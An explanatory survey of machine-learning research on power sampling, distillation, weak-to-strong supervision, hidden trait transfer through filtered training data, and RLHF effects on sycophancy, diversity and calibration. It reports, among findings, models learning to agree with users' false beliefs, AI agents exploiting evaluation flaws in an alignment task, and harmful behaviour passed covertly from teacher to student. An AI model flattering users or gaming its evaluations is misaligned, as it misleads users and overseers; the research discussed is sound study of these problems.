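Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics for the Qwen models and beat it on programming. The base models could therefore already produce many correct solutions that ordinary sampling missed. But in every row, lowering the token temperature alone achieved 60% to 80% of the improvement with almost no extra computation. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. A later method, *Power-SMC* (2026), targets the same distribution and is 7 to 40 times faster, with similar accuracy.

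Talwar and colleagues found that neither method samples accurately from its target with a realistic amount of computation. Instead, both mostly search for high-probability responses. A simpler search generated 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept copies of only the four most probable. It solved 70.0% of MATH500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC. Because these methods missed their target, they also avoided the collapse into short responses that more accurate sharpening caused.

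The gains also shrink against a stronger baseline. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at T = 0.6 instead of T = 1. Power sampling solved 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points more of MATH500 with three base models. With Qwen3-4B, however, it solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling. Power sampling had mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

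On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, power sampling beat greedy decoding in only one of four comparisons, and by less than half a point. It also raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Longer solutions may simply give the sampler more chances to make mistakes, but the result is a reason not to expect the MATH500 gains on harder problems.

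Sharpening whole responses can also make a majority vote less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, took eight responses to each problem at T = 1 and weighted each by its probability cubed. Because the responses were sampled from the model's distribution, this approximates a vote among responses sharpened with α = 4. In seven of nine combinations of model and test, the weighted vote was less accurate than an ordinary one. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model solved 34.1% of a set of olympiad problems with an ordinary vote, 15.7% with a weighted vote and 21.5% with a single response.

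The explanation is the same as for the answers 12 and 20 in the earlier example. Several moderately likely responses can agree on the right answer while one very likely response gives a wrong one. In one setting, Yang and colleagues found that sharpening raised the typical total probability of correct responses from 43% to 46%. But the strongest wrong answer gained more, so the right answer went from 13 percentage points ahead to 7 behind. When they instead weighted responses by rank and limited the advantage of the most probable ones, the weighted vote beat an ordinary vote in five of the nine combinations and was never more than about one point worse.

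## Students trained on a flawed teacher's answers

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The teacher replaces the human demonstrators, but developers can often see its probabilities and choose which of its answers the student learns from. They can therefore remove some errors, or make them permanent, before the student's training begins.

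### Four ways to use the same teacher

Suppose a teacher sampled at T = 1 is right 80% of the time. On nine questions in ten, it gives the right answer 85% of the time and each of three wrong answers 5% of the time. On the remaining tenth, it gives the right answer 35% of the time and the same wrong answer 65% of the time. The table shows how often a student would be right if it copied its training data perfectly and was also sampled at T = 1.

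| Training data | Questions with scattered errors | Questions with one common error | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's full probabilities | 85% | 35% | 80% |
| Sampled answers | 85% | 35% | 80% |
| Most probable answers | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Sampled answers, with wrong ones removed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows agree because sampled answers reproduce the teacher's probabilities on average. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* notes that training on samples and training on the full probabilities have the same objective. Each sample carries less information, though. On a question with scattered errors, where the teacher is right 85% of the time, the share of right answers in ten samples would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, while the full probabilities give the exact figure.

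Training a student only on the teacher's most probable answers has the same effect here as training it on the full probabilities and then lowering its temperature, except that a user can raise the temperature again. When one common error is the teacher's most probable answer to a question, training only on the most probable answers leaves out the right answer, so no temperature setting will recover it.

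Removing wrong answers requires a way to check them, and it also changes the mix of questions. With one sampled answer to each of 1,000 questions, the check would keep 765 answers to the 900 questions where the teacher's errors are scattered, but only 35 answers to the 100 harder questions. Ten samples per question would produce at least one right answer to about 99% of the harder questions. Developers without a checker could instead keep only the answers the teacher is confident in. Here, that would drop the harder questions instead of correcting them, and it would keep any mistake the teacher makes confidently.

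### Covering every answer or settling on one

A small student often cannot copy its teacher perfectly, so the training loss determines which differences matter most. Let p(y) be the teacher's probability for answer y and q(y) the student's. Two common losses are

forward KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

reverse KL = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

where KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Forward KL is the extra loss an imitator pays for departing from its demonstrators' frequencies. It becomes very large if the student almost never gives an answer that the teacher sometimes gives. Reverse KL becomes very large if the student often gives an answer that the teacher almost never gives. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) describes forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking.

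If a teacher's errors on a question are scattered and the student is too limited to match the teacher, the student can either cover all the teacher's answers and produce nonsense 30% of the time, or give the main answer almost every time.

| Student | Right answer | Each of three wrong answers | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all the answers | 55% | 5% | 30% | 0.37 | infinite |
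| Settles on the main answer | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Forward KL is lower for the first student and reverse KL is lower for the second, which is also far more accurate. But on a question with one common error, reverse KL is lower for a student that always makes that error (0.43) than for one that always gives the right answer (1.05).

Reverse KL does not remove errors by itself. Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student's distribution q equals the teacher's distribution p, so a student that can match the teacher will be right 80% of the time under either loss. The popular description of reverse KL as settling on one answer applies when something stops the student from matching the teacher.

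### Scoring text the student wrote

A student trained on its teacher's text can run into trouble once it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, much like the robot that drifts off course. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text, with the teacher supplying probabilities for each token. In a common version, each token earns a reward of

log p(token) − log q(token)

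so training favours tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does. Averaged over the student's own samples, this reward is the reverse KL with its sign changed. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that who writes the text and which KL the student minimizes are separate choices, though developers usually pair student-written text with reverse KL.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, illustrates the method with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. The larger teacher solved the puzzle, and its probabilities penalized the tokens that began the student's mistaken reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that followed predictably from the reasoning. The reward measures how likely the teacher would be to write the same thing next, not whether the text is true. If the teacher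 often makes a certain mistake, the student can earn a good score for making it too.

With a good teacher, on-policy distillation works well and takes little computation. Thinking Machines cites results from Qwen3's developers, whose student scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition after training on teacher-written text. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 hours. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a student's score from 60% to 70%. It estimated that this took between a ninth and a thirtieth of the computation that further training on teacher-written text would have needed, based on an extrapolation of how quickly that training would have improved the score.

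The student also needs some relevant ability already. If it never produces a token, a reward based only on the tokens it samples cannot make that token more likely. Developers therefore usually train it on some teacher-written text first. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL also makes a student's output less varied and gives unstable signals where the teacher is uncertain. To address this, they add forward KL to the loss.

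### A strong student with a weak supervisor

Distillation usually trains a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reversed this to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset and used it to label the other half. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and their training compute varied by a factor of about ten million.

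For comparison, the researchers also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for its performance. Their main measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student no better than its supervisor has recovered none of it.

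| Task | Labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, each with two possible labels | Supervisor's probabilities | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Supervisor's most probable move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when supervisor and student were closer |
| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred | Supervisor's probabilities | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

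Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the weakest results came from predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers align chatbots. In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, and training on labels from very weak supervisors made some of them worse at puzzles than they had been before any puzzle training. Using a series of models, each labelling examples for a slightly larger one, improved the chess results but helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on preferences.

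### How much the student copied

With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues used limited data and brief training, and their students had already learned much from ordinary text. The labels could therefore direct a student towards a task it largely knew how to do, without teaching it all of the teacher's mistakes.

The students still copied some mistakes. On all three tasks, they gave the same answer as their supervisor more than half the time, and their rate of agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a student gives the same answer on 80. At least 10 of those shared answers must be wrong, so the student copied at least a third of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

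Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Students copied more mistakes when they trained for longer. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on preferences, but identifying that moment required correct labels.

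The form of the mistakes mattered as much as their number. In one test, the researchers gave the supervisor a subset of the student's internal features, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student did little better than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels, as networks did when trained on corpora with scattered errors planted in them.

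Another test made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to each prompt, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. This is a serious problem for the comparison with human supervisors. Little in GPT-4's training would have taught it the habits of small language models, but that training included a vast amount of human text, with the bugs and myths that people repeat. A future model may reproduce human mistakes much more easily than it would a small model's mistakes.

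A second doubt is that the students had probably seen people answer similar questions correctly during pretraining. Burns and colleagues tested this with image models that had been pretrained on pictures without category labels. A student trained by a supervisor that was 56.6% accurate reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. At least in image recognition, then, a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen any labels in pretraining.

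### Rewarding the student's own confidence

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own answer. The student's training target becomes

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

where α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and the student thinks it is probably false. At α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 17.5%, so the student can keep its answer despite the label.

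Once α reaches 0.5, the student's own answer makes up at least half of the target. The supervisor's labels probably have much of their effect before then, by showing the student what the task is.

When the weakest supervisor trained the largest student, this confidence loss raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases they agreed with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor's.

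The confidence loss is a form of sharpening, so it can also reinforce a student's mistakes. It slightly reduced accuracy for smaller students, whose own answers were more accurate than the labels by a smaller margin. The rounding method assumed that half the statements in each batch were true, which was correct for these balanced datasets but rarely holds elsewhere. When the prompt included the supervisor's opinion, the loss recovered only about 5% of the gap.

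A simpler method was to train only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about, the top 5% to 20% in each class. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%.

### Which mistakes a student can inherit

Theorists have since tried to explain why the student does better than its labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups their explanations by the student's advantage over its supervisor, such as greater capacity, a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, or stopping before it has learned all the mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves by at least as much as it disagrees with the supervisor. According to the same paper, too much training on weak labels removes the benefit.

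Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a simple formula for one class of students, which make the closest possible fit to the labels using a fixed set of features. The supervisor's error has a part that those features can reproduce and a part that they cannot. The student inherits only the first part, so with errors measured as average squares,

student's error = A + reproducible part

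where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. Suppose A is 2 and the supervisor's error is 5. If only 1 of the 5 is reproducible, the student's error is 3 and it beats its supervisor. If 4 of the 5 is reproducible, the student's error is 6 and it does worse. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce very different students.

Li and Cai also prove that no number of unlabelled examples is guaranteed to show which supervisor is better. They construct two situations in which the correct answers differ but each supervisor and student gives the same outputs in both, so the better choice of supervisor in one is the worse choice in the other. Telling the situations apart requires some correct labels. The results cover only students whose predictions change in proportion to their labels, which excludes language models trained in the usual way. Still, the practical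 lesson that one cannot tell from a supervisor's accuracy how its mistakes will spread is consistent with the experiments by Burns and colleagues.

### Learning from a weak model's improvement

Several methods from 2026 avoid training the student to match the weak model's answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning, and trains a stronger student to change in the same direction. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability of the right answer from 20% to 40%. A stronger student that is right 70% of the time would get worse by imitating the small model. Suppose the student instead multiplies its probability for each answer by the same factor as the small model did. The right answer gets 0.7 × 2 and the wrong ones get 0.3 × 0.75, so after rescaling, the student is right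 86% of the time.

The paper reports improvements in students that already outperformed the trained small model. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to the difference between a stronger and a weaker small model. A direction can still be wrong if the small model's training also made some mistake more common. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) guards against this by using the teacher's direction only to strengthen changes that an automatic answer checker already supports. This limits the method to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

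AI agents have also searched for better ways to train on weak labels. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap between a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

That figure shows how much a student can recover when researchers can repeatedly check its progress against correct answers. It is weaker evidence for tasks on which nobody has those answers. Anthropic noted that the agents sometimes exploited flaws in the evaluation in ways its researchers had not expected, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains vanished in production.

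### Copying ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

Imitation can hide the fact that a student knows less than its teacher. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT's probabilities, so the researchers had only its sampled answers. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best student's replies to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

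Tests of factual knowledge gave a very different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. ChatGPT generated the targeted data, which was about 6,000 similar questions with answers.

| Model | Before imitation | After shared conversations | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
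| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | not applicable | not applicable |

The students learned to copy the style of ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student with the most training and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The students' answers also became less toxic, so copying style had some value.

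Most of the factual mistakes were therefore the students' own. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a small amount of further training mainly helps a model use what it has already learned. On this view, a strong student can be more accurate than a weak supervisor's labels because it has already learned more than the supervisor, while a weak student trained to answer questions beyond its knowledge learns to guess confidently.

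Ability can transfer with enough suitable data. Training on the targeted questions closed 64% of the gap to ChatGPT on that test for the 13-billion-parameter model, but only 36% for the smaller one. Thinking Machines later used 400,000 prompts with worked solutions to bring an 8-billion-parameter student to 60% on AIME. The 2023 results are evidence that cheap imitation doesn't give a model the general abilities of a much stronger one. They also show that raters without the time or expertise to check facts can miss this failure.

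### Traits that filtering leaves behind

Even a dataset with no wrong answers can pass on something nobody intended to teach. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026, first released in 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on them. The share of the copy's answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%, an effect they call subliminal learning.

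Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. They then had it solve school mathematics problems and kept only the correct solutions that showed no visible sign of the harmful behaviour. Students trained on these solutions gave harmful answers to about 8% of neutral prompts, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Filtering for correct answers was the best of the four options for the teacher at the start, but it did not remove the trait here.

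Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the teacher and student having started as the same model. The change that made the teacher prefer owls also slightly altered the numbers it wrote. When a copy of the original model is trained to reproduce those numbers, its parameters tend to shift in the same direction as the teacher's did. They prove that a small enough training step cannot move such a student away from the teacher's trait. In their experiments, transfer between language models mostly failed unless both came from the same or closely related origins.

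Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 13% when they left it out, close to the original 9%.

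Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained every parameter of a small base model. They also found it between models with different starting parameters, training data and designs, though it was usually much weaker. The effect also appeared in on-policy distillation, where the student wrote all the text and the teacher supplied only probabilities.

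The researchers' most direct evidence about the cause comes from replacing the teacher's number sequences with random numbers, keeping only how often the teacher had used each one. These random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer of animal preferences in the Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. Some students had therefore picked up a preference for an animal largely by learning how often their teacher wrote each number.

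## Human feedback and reinforcement learning

Imitation and distillation both train a model to match the frequencies of people's or a teacher model's outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's judgements. In mathematics and programming, they can come from a program that checks the answer.

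### Why rewards lead away from matching

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, which earn rewards r_A and r_B, and let q be the probability that the model answers A. Imitation training stops adjusting the log-odds of A once q matches the demonstrators' frequency. Training to maximise the average reward instead adjusts them in proportion to

q(1 − q)(r_A − r_B).

If A earns more than B, this is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so training continues until the model always answers A. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes the same point about text in general. A model that maximises reward alone ends up producing only its highest-scoring output, even if the scores capture people's preferences perfectly.

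To prevent this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

average reward − β KL

where KL is the reverse KL between the tuned model and the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With two answers, the adjustment becomes proportional to

q(1 − q)[(r_A − r_B) − β(rise in the log-odds of A)]

which reaches zero when the log-odds have risen by (r_A − r_B)/β. For any number of answers, the best distribution is

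q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where p(y) is the original probability and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a base model is right 60% of the time, correct answers earn a reward of 1, and wrong ones earn 0. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of the right answer by exp(2), or 7.39. Its weight is then 4.43 against 0.4 for the wrong answer, so accuracy rises to 92%. If raters mistakenly reward the wrong answer instead, its weight becomes 2.96 against 0.6 for the right one, and the error rate rises from 40% to 83%.

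| β | Accuracy if the right answer earns the reward | Error rate if the wrong answer earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 52% |
| 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 97% |

Unlike a lower temperature, a reward can change which answer is most probable. If 60% of demonstrators make the same error and the rest are right, rewarding the right answer at β = 0.5 would raise an imitator's accuracy from 40% to 83%. Rewards can remove shared errors that denoising makes worse, if whoever assigns the rewards knows the right answer.

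### How a slight preference becomes a habit

RLHF usually starts with imitation of good replies. Developers then show people pairs of replies and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which one they will prefer. The standard assumption resembles the formula for chess ratings. The probability that a rater prefers reply y to reply z is

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(z)])).

The reward model is itself an imitator, because its training loss is smallest when it matches how often raters prefer each reply. If it matches them exactly, the two formulas combine into

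new odds of y over z = old odds × (raters' odds of preferring y)^(1/β).

A reward difference of 1 means raters prefer y 73% of the time, or by odds of 2.72 to 1. At β = 0.5, the formula squares those odds, which gives the factor of 7.39 in the earlier example. Smaller values of β have much larger effects. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used β = 0.05. At that value, a preference of 55% to 45% would multiply the odds by 55, so a model that had given two replies equally often would give the preferred one 98% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but the calculation shows how a narrow majority among raters can become nearly constant behaviour in a model.

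Adding raters averages out individual mistakes but not biases they share. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that tunes the language model on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. The data included 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four raters from a pool of 227. DPO reproduced the raters' shared biases about length and formatting in every model tested. An adjusted method removed most of the bias, and a separate test with artificial biases of known size gave the same result.

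### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, is a well-studied example of a rater error that becomes a habit. Raters may prefer a reply that agrees with the user because it seems more supportive, or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate what tuning does with such a preference. Let p be the share of the original model's replies that agree with a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those replies, and m₀ the average over replies that correct the user. Tuning changes the share by

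p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀].

If the model starts out agreeing 40% of the time and agreement earns one extra point at β = 0.5, its rate of agreement again rises to 83%. A model that starts at only 2% would rise to 13%, so a model that already assigns high probability to the facts is partly protected.

Tuning can make a model agree with users more often even when correcting them gets a higher average reward. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while one in ten agreeing replies scores 3 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.3. If the model agreed half the time before tuning, a strong penalty for departing from its original behavior (β = 10) would leave it agreeing slightly less often. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.5), it would agree 94% of the time, because tuning weights each reply by the exponential of its score divided by β, which heavily favors the few highest-scoring replies.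 Checking a reward model's average scores would not reveal this problem.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's false belief. They added a wrong belief to factual questions, for example by suggesting a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies to each prompt that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The model was explicitly instructed to agree or correct, so its replies may differ from what it would normally write.

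The researchers then generated replies without those instructions and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. Across all prompts, a model tuned by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version trained only by imitation.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a user who is wrong. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example where agreement earns one extra point, this penalty is one point. But developers need a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model trained against a flawed detector may learn to exploit the flaws.

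Tuning can also correct errors that a base model copied from its training text. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters can recognise many myths as false, but their feedback doesn't help correct the ones they believe themselves.

### Why tuned models repeat themselves

Kirk and colleagues measured how RLHF affects the variety of a model's outputs by training a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1, before and after reinforcement learning. The later summaries were much less varied in wording and meaning, though a measure based on contradictions between them showed no meaningful difference. The later summaries were also better, as judged by GPT-4. Early tests on general instructions showed no clear loss of variety, possibly because the measures suit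 short texts better than long ones.

According to the formula, a stronger KL penalty should keep the tuned model closer to the original and so preserve more of its variety. But when Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, the summaries became worse and even less varied. The formula describes the best possible result of training, and this experiment suggests that actual training may not reach it.

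The formula also leaves a puzzle. If two jokes earn the same reward, tuning should not change how often the model tells one relative to the other, yet tuned models often tell the same joke again and again. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that the rewards are not really equal, because raters prefer typical text. Suppose the reward is

r(y) = true quality of y + α log p(y)

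where α measures the preference for text that the original model finds probable. The formula then gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(true quality / β).

Among replies of equal quality, the preference acts like a lower temperature applied to whole responses. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, which is the same as using a temperature of 0.5. A popular myth would therefore become more common unless raters marked it down for being false.

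To estimate α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model the researchers used to measure typicality. These estimates depend on the average log-probability per token and a particular rating scale, so they cannot be substituted directly into the formula, but they support the claim that raters prefer typical text for reasons other than correctness.

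*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty opposes but does not remove. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards. Two outcomes worth 7 and 3 points would occur 70% and 30% of the time, which is probability matching by design. The two explanations are compatible, since a preference for typical text creates reward differences and maximisation exaggerates them.

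Imitation training doesn't have the same built-in tendency. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it could bring a model's variety closer to its target's, whether the model started with too little variety or too much. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which imitation training preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After tuning, all the sampled answers had the same meaning on 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions.

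Users can recover some of the lost variety by changing how they prompt the model. *Verbalized Sampling* found that its namesake method, asking for several replies along with their probabilities, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one reply at a time and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, just asking for many answers.

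### Confidence after tuning

In 2023, OpenAI published plots, since reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, meaning its confidence closely matched its accuracy, but reinforcement learning weakened that match.

A reward for correct answers can make a model overconfident even if every reward is accurate. Suppose a model cannot tell 100 questions apart, and answer A is right on 60 of them and B on the other 40. A calibrated model answers A 60% of the time. But A earns an average reward of 0.6 and B only 0.4, so training with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.2/0.1). This raises the model's accuracy from 52% to 58%, but the model now answers A 92% of the time, although A is still right on only 60 questions.

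Ordinary scoring also encourages guessing, since a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so someone who is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering and should say "I don't know" instead.

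More recent experiments support the contrast between imitation and rewards. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same tasks in three ways. Imitating correct answers made confidence well calibrated, even though the model had already gone through reinforcement learning. Further reinforcement learning slightly reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose. DPO gave similar results.

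Base models are not always well calibrated, even before reinforcement learning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found average gaps of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on mathematics, and reinforcement learning made the overconfidence worse. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' earlier finding that calibration holds for short answers but not after step-by-step reasoning.

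Developers can train models directly for calibration. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), imitation training for calibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 34 points to 14, while rewarding only correct answers left the model poorly calibrated. On unfamiliar tasks, the imitation training cut the gap from 47 points to 25, but the model's confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

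### Rewards from a checker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answers, so raters' tastes no longer affect the reward, though a faulty checker can still reward mistakes. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula applies to RLVR and RLHF, and only the source of the reward differs. Because the formula multiplies existing probabilities, it can make a rare correct solution common but cannot create one that the base model would never write. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR has this limit in practice.

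The dispute centres on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@256 gives a rough idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

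Pass@1 (the average success rate on one attempt) and pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model has a 60% chance of solving each problem in the easier half of a test and a 2% chance for each problem in the harder half. Its pass@1 is 31% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on the easier half but lowers it to zero on the harder half, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

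Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models tuned with reinforcement learning solved more mathematics, programming and image-based problems than their base models when given a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model of 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its tuned version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

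A base model could solve nearly all the problems that its tuned version could. For two competition problems, the researchers also checked how probable the tuned model's solutions were under the base model, and found that they were among the kinds of response the base model was most likely to write. This suggests that training mainly moved probability towards solutions the base model already favoured, though two problems are a small sample.

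Less varied output explained only part of the loss. Raising the tuned model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher. Adding a small KL penalty kept pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so the penalty again failed to preserve variety.

By contrast, a student trained by distillation on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k. The teacher had supplied solutions that the student might never have found by itself.

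A model trained with RLVR learns only from its own attempts. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts and rewards those that beat the group's average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. With eight attempts and a 1% success rate, that happens 92% of the time. The model therefore learns little from the problems where it most needs a new approach.

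### Does it add ability?

The earliest objection was that a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, RLVR improved results at every k, the number of attempts allowed.

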